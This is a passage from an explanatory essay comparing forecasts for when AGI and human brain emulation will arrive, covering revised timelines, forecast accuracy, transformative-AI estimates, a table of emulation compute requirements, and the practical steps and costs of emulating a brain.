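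The project forecast the same event before and after its revision, so the revision is a clear example of a change in belief. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. As late as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly moved. By November, all three thought the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

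Comparing the project's headlines over the whole year is riskier because they refer to different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. Replacing researchers is presumably harder than replacing programmers, so the outlook changed more between spring and November than the two dates suggest.

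Erdil also seems to disagree with the project about what will happen, since he gives a lower probability to AI that outperforms experts, even with an extra year for it to arrive. However, his 20% is for AI that results from an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, so he could give a somewhat higher probability to AI that reached the same level more gradually.

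### Who has been right so far

Todd scored forecasts against about 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, while AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still underestimated progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026.

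AI time horizons also grew quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

This record is a good reason to treat the panel's date of 2050 as too late, but not to shift every date earlier by the same amount. The forecasts that failed were mostly about benchmarks and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and they were right.

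### Dates for transformative AI

Few forecasters give a year for transformative AI, but the institute's panel made a related forecast of how important AI will be in 2040. It used a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

These experts gave a 70% chance that AI would match the impact of electricity by 2040, which is enough to count as transformative in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme. They gave a 35% chance that it would match the impact of agriculture by then, as Karnofsky's definition requires. Both figures are higher than the 20% chance they gave AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because one set of numbers consists of averages and the other of medians, but it suggests that many of the experts expect AI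 to transform the world before it can outdo professionals in every office job.

Forecasts of economic growth are much more cautious. Tetlock and co-authors (2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public for a Chicago Fed working paper. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but US growth of only 2.5% a year. That is slightly above the 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts from government and business, but far below the 20–30% that Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires.

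### Dates for brain emulation

The 2008 roadmap estimated when a $1 million computer would be fast enough to emulate a human brain at each level of detail. These are its earliest dates, which assume that supercomputers kept improving at the same rate.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 |
| 4. Firing neurons and synapses | 10^18 | 2019 |
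| 5. Electrical currents within cells | 10^22 | 2033 |
| 6. Neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10^25 | 2044 |
| 7. Proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2048 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 |
| 9. Positions of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2063 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 |

Two of these dates have passed. Fifteen H100s, which cost well under $1 million, are fast enough for level 3. Level 4 needs about 15,000. At $30,000 each, those would cost $450 million. If a dollar keeps buying 1.5 times as much computing each year, the hardware for level 4 will cost $1 million in about 2041, and the hardware for level 5 will cost that in about 2064.

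Missing the 2019 date did little to delay emulation, because a serious project could spend far more than $1 million on computers. The lack of the map and measurements is a much bigger obstacle.

More recent forecasts take the biology into account. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, said human brain emulation was likely "a few decades away". It reported that scientists think fully emulating a fruit fly or larval zebrafish could take three to eight years, or until roughly 2029 to 2034. Anton Arkhipov, a researcher at the institute, co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, so the institute's estimates and the report's shouldn't count as independent.

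The date for a fly emulation also depends heavily on the definition. The best fly models of 2026 already come close to a minimal emulation, so one could arrive well before 2029. The stricter standard that Schons prefers might take more than eight years to meet.

Schons writes that if trends continue, scientists may soon reliably record a small insect's whole brain, but may not record a mouse's until late this century, if ever.

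### Which is likely to come first

Most people who compare the two now expect AGI before a human emulation. Several of the AGI forecasts in the table fall within three years, and AI has far more funding and people working on it. The order is much less certain for anyone who accepts the panel's median of 2050 for AGI, because the forecast of "a few decades" for human emulation, counted from 2026, could also mean 2050. A fly emulation could easily come before AGI under many definitions.

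AGI would probably bring emulation forward, so expecting AGI in 2028 is hard to square with assuming that emulation will still take decades. AI could trace neurons, design experiments and write the simulation software. But even if AI did all the thinking instantly, a human emulation would probably take at least a year, because much of the work is physical and has to happen in order.

Researchers would first have to measure how synapses change as a brain learns. Neurons grown in a dish take months to mature, and simulating a synapse molecule by molecule instead would currently cost at least a thousand times as much per measurement. Researchers would then need to scan a mouse's brain, emulate it and check that the emulation learned as mice do before risking a human brain.

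Preserving, expanding and staining a human brain would take several weeks, however many machines were available. Imaging it in a month rather than a year would require 192,000 fast microscopes instead of 16,000. If everything worked at the first attempt, the whole project might take six months and cost $10 billion or more, but a single failed mouse test could extend it past a year.

A superintelligent AI might find a quicker way to emulate a brain, but it would still have to extract an enormous amount of information from it. There might also be little demand for human emulations if AGI could already do the same work much more cheaply.

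Money could narrow the gap before AGI arrives. A few billion dollars might pay for the microscopes, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone learns to turn the images into a working model. The most helpful discovery would be a reliable way to predict what a synapse does from its appearance, which Kording and colleagues hope to develop. If this method worked in the retina and then throughout a mouse's brain, investors would have a much better reason to pay for a human scan.

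Even then, emulation would probably come first only if AGI were delayed. AI training might stall on tasks that nobody can score quickly, or governments might stop it. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause of a year or two would hardly affect the order, but one lasting decades could give neuroscientists time to finish first, unless it also took away the AI tools they use to trace neurons.

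If emulation did come first, a human emulation might be the first AGI by Legg's definition. But at $54,800 an hour, it would be far too expensive to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which allows at most $1,000 for work a person would do for $200.
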